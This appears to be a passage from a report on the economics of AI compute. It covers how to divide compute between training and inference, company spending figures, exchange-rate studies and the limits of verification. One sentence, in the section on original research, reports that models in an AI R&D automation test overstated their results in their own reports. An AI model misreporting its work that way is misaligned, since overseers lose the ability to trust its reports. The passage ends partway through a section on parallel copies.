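A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step job without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step job. On a 200-step job, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 13% to 82%. To finish as many jobs with the less accurate model, an operator would need about six times as many copies and a reliable way to spot the failures.

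This does not fully answer Ord, because gaining the last 0.9 percentage points of accuracy means removing nine-tenths of the errors. When errors are rare, a model must halve its error rate per step to finish jobs twice as long. If that rate fell as slowly as test loss does in Ord's example, halving it would still take a million times the compute. The reply works only if errors on real tasks fall much faster than test loss as training compute grows.

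Sinha and colleagues tested part of this with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without an error. Larger models completed many more steps before making an error, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew. Taking a majority vote among several answers did not produce the same benefit. But the experiment included at most four sizes from any model family, too few to establish how errors fall as training compute grows.

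Once a model had made mistakes, it became more likely to make others, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. They could also do far more steps at once. DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four without writing out its reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100. R1 needed extra training to learn to reason this way, and it needs extra inference compute every time it does.

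## The case for dividing compute between the two

Most operators, like DeepSeek with R1, pay for both training and inference and have to decide how much to spend on each. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil argues that as long as training and inference can partly replace each other, neither should use many times as much compute as the other.

### Equal work for less compute

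Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it for customers. Suppose also that with ten times the training compute, it could serve the same customers equally well using a tenth of the inference compute. Using 10 units for each would then cut its total from 101 units to 20. A developer that started with 100 units of training and 1 of inference could save just as much by training a model with less compute and running it longer on each job.

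The trade need not be one for one. Suppose $\beta$ orders of magnitude of training compute replace $\alpha$ orders of magnitude of inference compute, so that the exchange rate is $c = \alpha/\beta$. Let $T$ be the training compute and $I$ the inference compute. The developer can multiply $T$ by $10^{\beta t}$ and $I$ by $10^{-\alpha t}$, for any small $t$ above or below zero, without changing performance. Its total compute is then

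$$S(t) = 10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I.$$

If $T$ and $I$ are already the cheapest combination, no small change in either direction can lower the total. The slope of $S$ at $t = 0$ must therefore be zero, which gives

$$\beta T = \alpha I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} = \frac{c}{c+1}.$$

Inference gets the remaining $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Each 1% increase in training compute saves $c$% of the inference compute. The extra training uses as much compute as it saves when the training budget is $c$ times the inference budget.

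Erdil checks the rule with a budget of 300 units and an exchange rate of two, meaning that a tenfold increase in training compute replaces a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A developer that splits the budget evenly has 150 units for each use. If it raises training compute by 26% (0.1 orders of magnitude) and cuts inference compute by 37% (0.2 orders of magnitude), it does the same work with about 283 units, saving 17. The rule gives 200 units to training and 100 to inference. From there, the same change raises the total to 315 units, and the opposite change raises it to 317.

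The even split was wrong in this example, but it wasted only about 6% of the budget. Small departures from the best split are cheap and large ones are very expensive. If the exchange rate is one at every split, the formula gives these figures:

| Split between the two uses, either way round | Extra compute needed for the same work |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | none |
| 60 / 40 | 2% |
| 70 / 30 | 9% |
| 80 / 20 | 25% |
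| 90 / 10 | 67% |
| 99 / 1 | about 400% |

The argument is therefore strong against lopsided budgets but a weak guide to the exact split. One use would deserve ten times as much compute as the other only if the exchange rate were above 10 or below 0.1. Erdil takes it to be about one. The figures in Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) imply a rate between one and two, and therefore a training share between a half and two-thirds.

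The rule also applies when demand grows. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute for training and 10 for inference, and its customers now want a hundred times as much work. If it only runs more copies, it will need 10 units of training and 1,000 of inference. At an exchange rate of one, it could do the same work with 100 of each, because the stronger model would need a tenth of the inference compute per job. At this exchange rate, extra demand is as good a reason to train a better model as to run more copies.

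### What the rule takes for granted

The rule applies only where a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. Erdil points out that this trade only needs to hold near the developer's current split for the rule to identify the best split nearby. A saving as large as the one from 101 units to 20 requires it to hold over a full order of magnitude in each direction. He thinks his conclusion would most likely fail because developers run out of known methods for trading one use for the other. If a developer has already used every method that reduces inference compute and still has a huge number of customers, inference will dominate its budget and more training won't help. The rule also doesn't apply where running a model more cannot replace training at all, as with the model that fails every time it tries to design a bridge.

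Training happens once, while inference continues for as long as customers use the model, so $I$ has to cover the model's whole working life. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took 140 days to train on 10,000 chips. An even split means running it on about 3,800 chips if it stays in service for a year, or on 20,000 if a successor replaces it after ten weeks. A developer that replaces its models quickly needs either many customers or training runs that use little compute.

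Chips also get cheaper, so a unit of inference compute next year will probably cost less than a unit of training compute today. With prices included, the rule still holds for spending but not for FLOP. At an exchange rate of one, the developer should spend equally on training and inference, and if later compute costs half as much, the inference budget will buy twice as much compute as the training budget. A similar correction applies when memory limits leave chips partly idle during inference. Comparing spending is therefore a better test of the rule than comparing operation counts.

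Erdil assumes that developers know future demand. Suppose a developer expects to need 100 units of compute for inference and, at an exchange rate of one, uses another 100 for training. If a tenth of the expected work arrives, it uses 110 units in total, when 63 would have been enough if it had known the demand in advance. If ten times the expected work arrives, it uses 1,100 units, when 632 would have been enough. In both cases it uses 74% more compute than necessary. But if demand is higher than expected, the developer can train a stronger model partway through, whereas if demand is lower, it cannot recover the compute already used for training. A developer unsure of demand therefore has a reason to train somewhat less than the rule suggests.

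The rule determines how to divide a budget, but not how large the budget should be. It also doesn't determine whether doubling the compute for both uses would more than double the output, which affects how fast an operator can grow.

### How companies divide their compute

Erdil's argument began with the coincidence that OpenAI seemed to use about as much compute for a year of inference as for a training run. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion with it. The comparison ignores differences in size between the models OpenAI was running.

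Spending figures allow a better comparison. They usually count final training runs and experiments together as research and development (R&D) compute. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split between the two. That agrees with the total cloud spending of $16.3 billion given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and the inference costs of $8.4 billion reported by Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Epoch AI has also estimated the split at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

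| | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.9 billion | $8.4 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for the two American companies are rough. OpenAI's for 2024 come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. The documents list $1 billion for research compute, but that is one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI doubled it on the assumption that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. Epoch AI worked out Anthropic's inference spending from press reports of its revenue and profit margin. In an analysis of what it cost to run GPT-5, Epoch AI assumed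 a slightly different split for OpenAI in 2025, with 40% of the company's compute going to inference.

The companies also differ in which compute they count. OpenAI's figures leave out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. If that compute cost as much in 2024 as OpenAI's own inference, which is probably an overestimate, inference's share would rise from 26% to 42%. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell its Claude models, so its inference figure probably includes that compute.

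Every company in the table except Z.ai spent less than ten times as much on one use as on the other. Erdil predicted this, but the prediction is easy to meet because any R&D share between 9% and 91% fits it. Z.ai's split would be the cheapest way to serve its customers only if ten times the training compute could replace $10^{20}$ times the inference compute, which is absurd. More likely, Z.ai is building models for customers it hopes to win later. It also releases the weights of many of its models, so other people pay for some of the inference.

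Growth can make a balanced company look as if it favours training. A developer has to train a model before customers can use it, so this year's R&D pays for models that will get much of their use next year. If we compare OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024 with its inference spending in 2025, R&D's share is 37% instead of 74%. The share is 36% if we compare R&D spending in 2025 with the $14.1 billion that Sacra gives as the projection for inference in 2026. A full year is probably too long a delay, because models often go on sale within months of training. The best comparison would therefore give a share between these and the ones in the table, a range that includes an even split.

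OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If inference takes the projected $14.1 billion of that, about 72% will be left for R&D, nearly the same share as in 2024. But the two figures come from separate sources, and inference may cost more than that. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July 2026, about twice its level at the end of 2025.

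Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives a total of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, against revenue of $33.2 billion. Serving customers accounts for only part of that total. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, inference would have cost $19.9 billion in those nine months, more than the entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar of revenue must have fallen. An even split in 2026 would put inference at about 28 cents per dollar of revenue.

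A developer may be unable to switch some of this compute to research because, as Epoch AI notes, it may not control the chips behind sales made through cloud marketplaces. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) criticises the company for not disclosing how much it pays each of them.

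### Experiments as a third use

In Erdil's example, training compute is what it takes to produce one model's weights, but R&D compute covers far more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs, which produced the released models, took 9.6% of R&D compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The companies spent the rest on trial runs of various sizes, tests of new ideas, artificial training data and models they never released.

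For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from the share-sale documents. They estimated the FLOP that went into each released model and converted it to dollars, using assumptions about how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost to rent. The results are sensitive to individual models. A video generator called Hailuo 02 accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, but it could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run.

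OpenAI's 2024 spending therefore divides into roughly $0.5 billion for final training runs, $4.5 billion for experiments and other research, and $1.8 billion for inference. Inference cost nearly four times as much as the final runs, but R&D as a whole cost nearly three times as much as inference. By Erdil's rule, OpenAI spent too little on training if only the final runs count as training, and too much if experiments count as well.

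The same algebra applies to three uses. Increasing any use by 1% costs 1% of what the developer already spends on it, so the cheapest division gives each use a share proportional to how much a 1% increase in it would improve performance. OpenAI's division in 2024 would have been the best one only if 1% more compute for experiments helped about nine times as much as 1% more for final runs. This may be true, since a discovery about training methods can improve every later model, while a final run improves only one. But nobody seems to have measured it, and a discovery is worth less to the developer once competitors copy it.

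A company that can copy others should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this among the three developers. MiniMax, which was behind the frontier, spent a larger share of its compute on final runs than OpenAI did, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

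According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. New ways of training models to reason had made post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

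OpenAI could have used the saving to give a model as large as GPT-4.5 much more post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because it was under competitive pressure to release a model soon and lacked the time, experiment compute and high-quality practice data to work out how. If so, a larger budget for the final run would not have helped much by itself. An operator with 10,000 extra chips could likewise have enough compute for a bigger training run but not know enough to make it worthwhile.

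### Running copies to improve the weights

A developer can also use inference to improve training. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a customer's request, from inference during training, in which a developer has a model use more compute on problems and then trains on the results. Both run copies of an existing model, but inference during training can improve the answers to every later request, not just the current one.

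Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at practice tasks, is one example. It used to take up a tiny part of training, but Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute on it as on pretraining to develop Grok 4. Synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, is another. A developer can have a reasoning model write many proofs or programs, check them automatically, and add the best to the pretraining data for the next model. For essays and other work that a computer can't check, the developer could have the model write many drafts, edit them heavily and assess the results, though its judgements would be less reliable. Ord also mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of the earlier o1.

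As a result, the split between training and inference depends on how one counts. Suppose a company uses half its compute to serve customers and half for R&D, and three-fifths of the R&D compute goes to reinforcement learning attempts and synthetic data. Then 80% of its compute goes to running copies, even though only half serves customers. It can also be unclear how much compute to attribute to each model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Leaving it out makes the small model seem to have required very little compute, but including all of it ignores other uses the large model may have.

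An operator can use inference once, during training, to reduce the compute a model needs for every later job. Suppose a model needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning to do a certain kind of job well. The operator has it make ten attempts at each of a million practice problems, which takes 100 billion tokens, and then trains it to give the best answers with only 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Training on a million short answers adds little to the compute used for the attempts. If the new version works equally well, it saves 9,000 tokens per job, so the operator recovers the compute after about 11 million jobs. For fewer jobs than that, the operator would use less compute by keeping the original model and its longer reasoning.

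The operator could then let the improved model reason for longer, train on those better answers, and repeat. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which went through more than a thousand rounds in 40 days. Ord calls the process iterated distillation and amplification, because extra inference amplifies the model's ability and training distils the result into the weights, so the model no longer needs the extra inference. If this worked as well for language models, compute spent on running copies would keep improving the weights, and each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run. In October 2025, Ord knew of no developer that had managed this with a language model. The gains might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model than the last. The process might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

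## How much inference can replace training

The rule for dividing compute depends on the exchange rate $c$, which Erdil took to be about one. Researchers have estimated $c$ for board games, mathematics and science questions, and most of their estimates lie between 0.5 and 2. But the exchange rate isn't useful for tasks that extra inference doesn't improve. Whether extra inference helps depends largely on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

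An operator can use extra inference compute for longer reasoning, for many separate attempts at a problem (repeated sampling), or for search, which works on unfinished solutions. In search, a program has the model propose several next steps, scores them and continues from the best, much as AlphaGo Zero did with moves in Go. With enough chips, a thousand samples can run at once and take no longer than one, whereas longer reasoning makes the customer wait longer.

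### Recognising a right answer

As before, $n$ independent attempts, each with probability $p$ of success, include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1%, then 100 attempts give

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and 300 attempts give 95%. An operator may find it hard to tell a low $p$ from a $p$ of zero, which no number of attempts can overcome. After 1,000 failures in a row, it can be fairly confident that $p$ is below 0.3%. The true value might be one in ten thousand, in which case about 7,000 attempts would give an even chance of success, or it might be zero.

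The 63% is the chance that at least one of the 100 answers is correct. Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct. When an automatic test can identify the correct attempts, every covered problem gets solved. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with tests for checking each fix. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with single attempts.

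If all the faults had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed almost all of them. Real problems vary in difficulty, and extra attempts do little for the hardest. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, succeeded in 27% of its attempts. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced 96% coverage. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage still reached 98% with enough attempts, so the model had a tiny chance of solving most of those 44. The customer would have seen little of this improvement without a way to identify the correct answers. Choosing the most common answer gave a score that stalled near 43%.

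Iyengar also works out the effect of an unreliable check. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\tau$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the operator gives the customer a random accepted answer. Each attempt produces an answer that is both correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. After $n$ attempts, the chance that the customer gets a correct answer is

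$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right).$$

The part in large brackets is the chance that the checker has accepted something, and it approaches one as the attempts accumulate. The fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts don't change it, so it sets a ceiling. These are the results for a model that succeeds 1% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers:

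| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success after 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 57% | 90% |
| 1% | 41% | 48% |
| 5% | 15% | 15% |

Wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 99 to 1 here, so even a fairly strict checker accepts many of them. Better training raises the ceiling by raising $p$. With the checker in the last row, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would reach 82%. But some of that gain may disappear in practice. On three sets of programming problems, Iyengar found that tests accepted more of the wrong programs when a more capable model had written them.

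Checking each answer several times helps less than one might hope, because checkers tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar used as judges. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise argues that more compute cannot by itself separate the wrong answers that pass a check from the right ones.

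Extra attempts can do harm if the operator picks the answer that a poor judge scores highest, whereas under Iyengar's formula they stop helping but never do harm. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a simple statistical model of this in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*. In the model, more attempts steadily reduce the error if the judge's standard is close to the truth. If the standard is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the judge badly overrates. They saw a similar pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions and a weak language model scored the answers. With a much better judge, the error kept falling almost without interruption.

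### The early estimates

The first careful measurement came from a game, where the rules determine exactly who won. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how many positions each network searched before a move, from 1 to 512. On a 9×9 board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search compute, so $c$ was $\log_{10} 15$, or about 1.2. If the same rate held, a hundred times the training compute would replace about 225 times the search compute.

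Jones hadn't expected training and inference compute to be so easy to exchange, and suggested that search is effective because it only has to improve the current move, while training has to improve play in every position. More training can replace search only until the network looks at one position per move, because search can't be reduced any further.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) surveyed techniques for exchanging training and inference compute, and Epoch AI reproduced their table when it argued for balancing the two. The table below gives the largest exchange Villalobos and Atkinson found for each technique, in orders of magnitude. The last column shows the average exchange rate, which is one figure divided by the other.

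| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Pruning (removing the less useful weights) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Inference can replace by far the most training compute when answers are easy to check, but this exchange also takes the most extra inference for a given cut in training. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute can match a larger one if it uses a million times as much inference compute on each job. Suppose the larger model takes $10^{25}$ FLOP to train and $10^{15}$ FLOP per job, which is about 5,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. The smaller model saves nearly all the training compute, but each job takes $10^{21}$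 FLOP, so the operator uses up the saving after 10,000 jobs. This makes sense for a few very valuable problems, such as finding a flaw in important software, but not for a service with millions of customers.

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute, in return for increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. Forethought summarised the early work similarly, saying that ten times the inference compute often helped as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* adds that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, beyond which each further step saves less.

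Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this period in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested whether a small model with extra inference could beat one about 14 times larger that answered only once, if both used the same total compute. The small model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, either revised its own answers repeatedly or searched for good ones with the help of another model that scored each step. The test was 500 problems from MATH.

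The amount of extra inference in this comparison depends on how much work the operator expects. Let $X$ be the number of tokens in training and $Y$ the number that customers will need from a model that answers once. The larger model multiplies the compute for both by 14. By the usual approximations, the small model can match the larger one's total by using

$$14 + 39\,\frac{X}{Y}$$

times its normal inference compute on each question. If customers need a tenth as many tokens as training used, the small model gets about 400 times its normal inference. If they need ten times as many, it gets only 18 times. On easy questions, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference usually won in either case. On harder ones, it could win when customers needed few tokens, but training won when they needed many. On the hardest questions, extra inference did very little.

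Two choices favoured the small model. The researchers made 2,048 attempts at each question to sort the questions by difficulty and decide how to use the small model's inference compute, but they left those attempts out of the total. They also gave the larger model no extra inference, although a real operator could have given it some. However, the small model was limited by methods that developers have since improved a great deal, and it couldn't revise its work usefully until the researchers had trained it to.

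In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) returns to these experiments and describes two limits that no exchange rate captures. Extra inference makes customers wait, and it treats every request separately. If fifty people ask about the same document, the model works through it fifty times. Snell's remedy is to have the model work through the document before anyone asks about it. This cost more than ordinary inference when few questions followed and less when many did. Doing reusable work in advance gives inference one of the main advantages of training.

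### Newer measurements

The early studies used models that answered without much reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) studied more recent models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has proposed an international agreement to limit training compute, and such a limit would achieve little if developers could make up the difference with inference.

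Ruiloba Portilla collected public results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and grouped the models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated over the whole test. The comparison used the average of the ten best scores in each group. To score 70%, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

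Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, because a larger model uses more compute on each one. Under the standard recipe, the larger model would have about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as many parameters. The smaller one would then use 14 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as much compute, and $c$ would fall from 1.16 to about 0.66. The correction is smaller for many recent models, which use only part of their weights on each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many weights per token. With a ratio of 1.4, the smaller model would use about ten times as much compute on GPQA, and $c$ would be about one.

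Other features of the data make the figure even rougher. Each group covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models from the two groups could differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 30. For most commercial models, the training compute is itself an estimate. The groups also mix models from different years and developers, so some of the apparent effect of training compute may come from better methods or data.

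The two gpt-oss models avoid that last problem, since OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every level of inference, but its advantage varied widely between tests. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from each additional token. On another test, which uses simulated customers, the smaller one gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to gain more from extra tokens on harder tests. For each period, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, although that number has grown on most tests as models have improved. The analysis covers longer reasoning but not repeated sampling, which might have raised the limits where answers are easy to check.

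In their study of repeated sampling, Roberts and colleagues compared models given equal compute for training and equal compute for answering. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model trained on about 115 billion tokens had enough compute for 27 attempts, while a 455-million-parameter model trained by the standard recipe had enough for two. The small model's attempts included the right word 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the larger model. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, the rates were 57.9% and 18.4%.

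Someone who could pick the right word out of 27 guesses would hardly need the model, so the small model's advantage applies to work that is easy to check reliably, such as software with good tests. Both models used the same training compute, so the experiment also doesn't show how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute.

The exchange rate may also change as a model improves. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly, in which some problems are inherently harder than others. The share of problems still unsolved after $n$ attempts falls roughly in proportion to

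$$n^{-b}.$$

A hundredfold increase in attempts leaves a tenth of the failures if $b$ is 0.5, and a hundredth if $b$ is 1. In Levi's model, $b$ starts low and rises with more training data, up to a limit set by how many problems are inherently hard. A poorly trained model fails on many moderately difficult problems, and repeated attempts help little with those. More training eliminates these failures, and further attempts then reduce the remaining failures faster.

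Levi advises training until $b$ stops rising and then spending further compute on more attempts. In two small experiments, $b$ rose and levelled off as predicted. One used labelled images and the other used a small language model learning school mathematics. The theory assumes a perfect check and a network in which only the last layer is trained, so an operator of a frontier model cannot use it to decide when to stop training. But it suggests that training and inference complement each other in the early stages, so an operator that moves to more attempts too soon gets less from each one.

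### Reinforcement learning against longer reasoning

Reasoning models such as R1 depend on both reinforcement learning and extra inference. In October 2025, Ord compared the two using OpenAI's published charts of its o1 model's scores on AIME, a competition mathematics exam. About 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%, while about 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Ord infers that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

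This makes the exchange rate for reinforcement learning about a half, so ten times as much reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times as many reasoning tokens. Later models fit this pattern. For example, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still a very efficient use of compute at first, because it started from so little, but it becomes less efficient as its share of training compute grows. If a developer increases it from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%, and the gain equals that from tripling inference on every job. Measured against total training compute, $c$ is about 13. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same gain,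 and $c$ falls to about 0.65.

Ord then estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that such a step is worth 1,000 times as much inference, a figure Ord attributes partly to Jones. Jones's rate gives 225, which would lower the estimate to about 50,000. Either increase is far too large to be practical for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. But the evidence is thin. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of the o1 charts, and most of the data come from one kind of mathematics exam. Better practice problems or training methods could also change the slope.

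Ord concluded that progress would increasingly depend on inference, which developers have to pay for again on every job. That could make the best AI work too expensive to be useful. One reply is that inference becomes a problem only when its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge for the same job. Suppose an AI system uses $5 of compute on a job for which a person would charge $100, and its successor uses $50 on a job for which a person would charge $1,000. The compute bill has risen tenfold, but the customer gets ten times as much work, and the bill is still 5% of the human price. If the successor instead needed $50 for the original $100 job, that share would rise to 50%.

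The reply fits how businesses buy work, and it means that rising token counts alone don't show that inference is becoming uneconomic. But it describes an expected pattern, using illustrative numbers instead of measured ones. It also predicts that every model eventually reaches jobs too long for it, after which its costs rise much faster than the human price. In its example for work that is easy to check, eight times the inference might double the length of job a model can finish. A system that starts at 5% of the human price would then reach 20% after one doubling and 80% after two. At that point, the operator would need a better model to take on longer work at a profit.

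### Where the exchange works

Mathematical proof is close to the ideal case for inference, because proof-checking software such as Lean accepts almost no incorrect proofs. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and they put the proof into Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem.

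The proofs show that current training and inference together can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but not how much each contributed. The date of a discovery doesn't indicate how much inference the search took, since one copy might have worked for a week or a hundred thousand copies for an hour, and failed attempts at the same problem also count toward the total. The models were also far better trained than any in the exchange-rate studies. To measure an exchange rate, someone would have to give an older model enough extra inference to find the same proof and record how much it needed.

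Software repair with good tests resembles proof, but the tests are weaker. Repeated attempts can replace a good deal of training, as the SWE-bench result shows, until too many of the delivered repairs are wrong ones that happen to pass. When reasoning can't be checked automatically, as with an unfamiliar science question, thinking longer is a better use of inference than making more attempts. The GPQA figures suggest an exchange rate of about two-thirds to a little over one, until scores level off. For essays, advice and other work that depends on a judge's opinion, the quality of the judge limits how much more attempts can help, and compute may be better spent on improving the judge.

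Extra inference helps least when a model makes its mistake before it starts to reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. If a model misreads a diagram, a longer chain of thought probably builds on the misreading. Extra reasoning is similarly limited when a question depends on an obscure fact, unless the model can look it up.

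Original research is harder to classify. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Much of the cost was experiment compute, so the result does not isolate the effect of inference. But it shows why inference has difficulty replacing training in research. Each idea has to be tested in an expensive experiment, which rules out millions of attempts. The models also overstated their results in their own reports, so their judgement was a poor substitute for experiments. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

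## When the work of many copies adds up

Independent attempts at a problem are easy to spread over many copies, because no attempt has to wait for another. So is most work for separate customers. If one copy prepares 20 tax returns a day, a thousand copies can prepare about 20,000. Copies that share one large project, such as designing a new chip, have to divide the work, avoid repeating one another and fit the parts together, so a thousand of them may get much less than a thousand times as much done as one copy would.

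### Separate jobs and shared projects

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) attributes the difference to what the work produces. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, land and machines can make at least twice as many goods, because it can run two copies of its original operation. Doubling a research effort may not double its useful output, because two teams might make the same discovery, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing when everyone can already use the first.

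Shared projects also contain steps that have to wait for other steps. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on speed. If a share $s$ of a project must be done in sequence, and $n$ copies divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one copy by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}.$$

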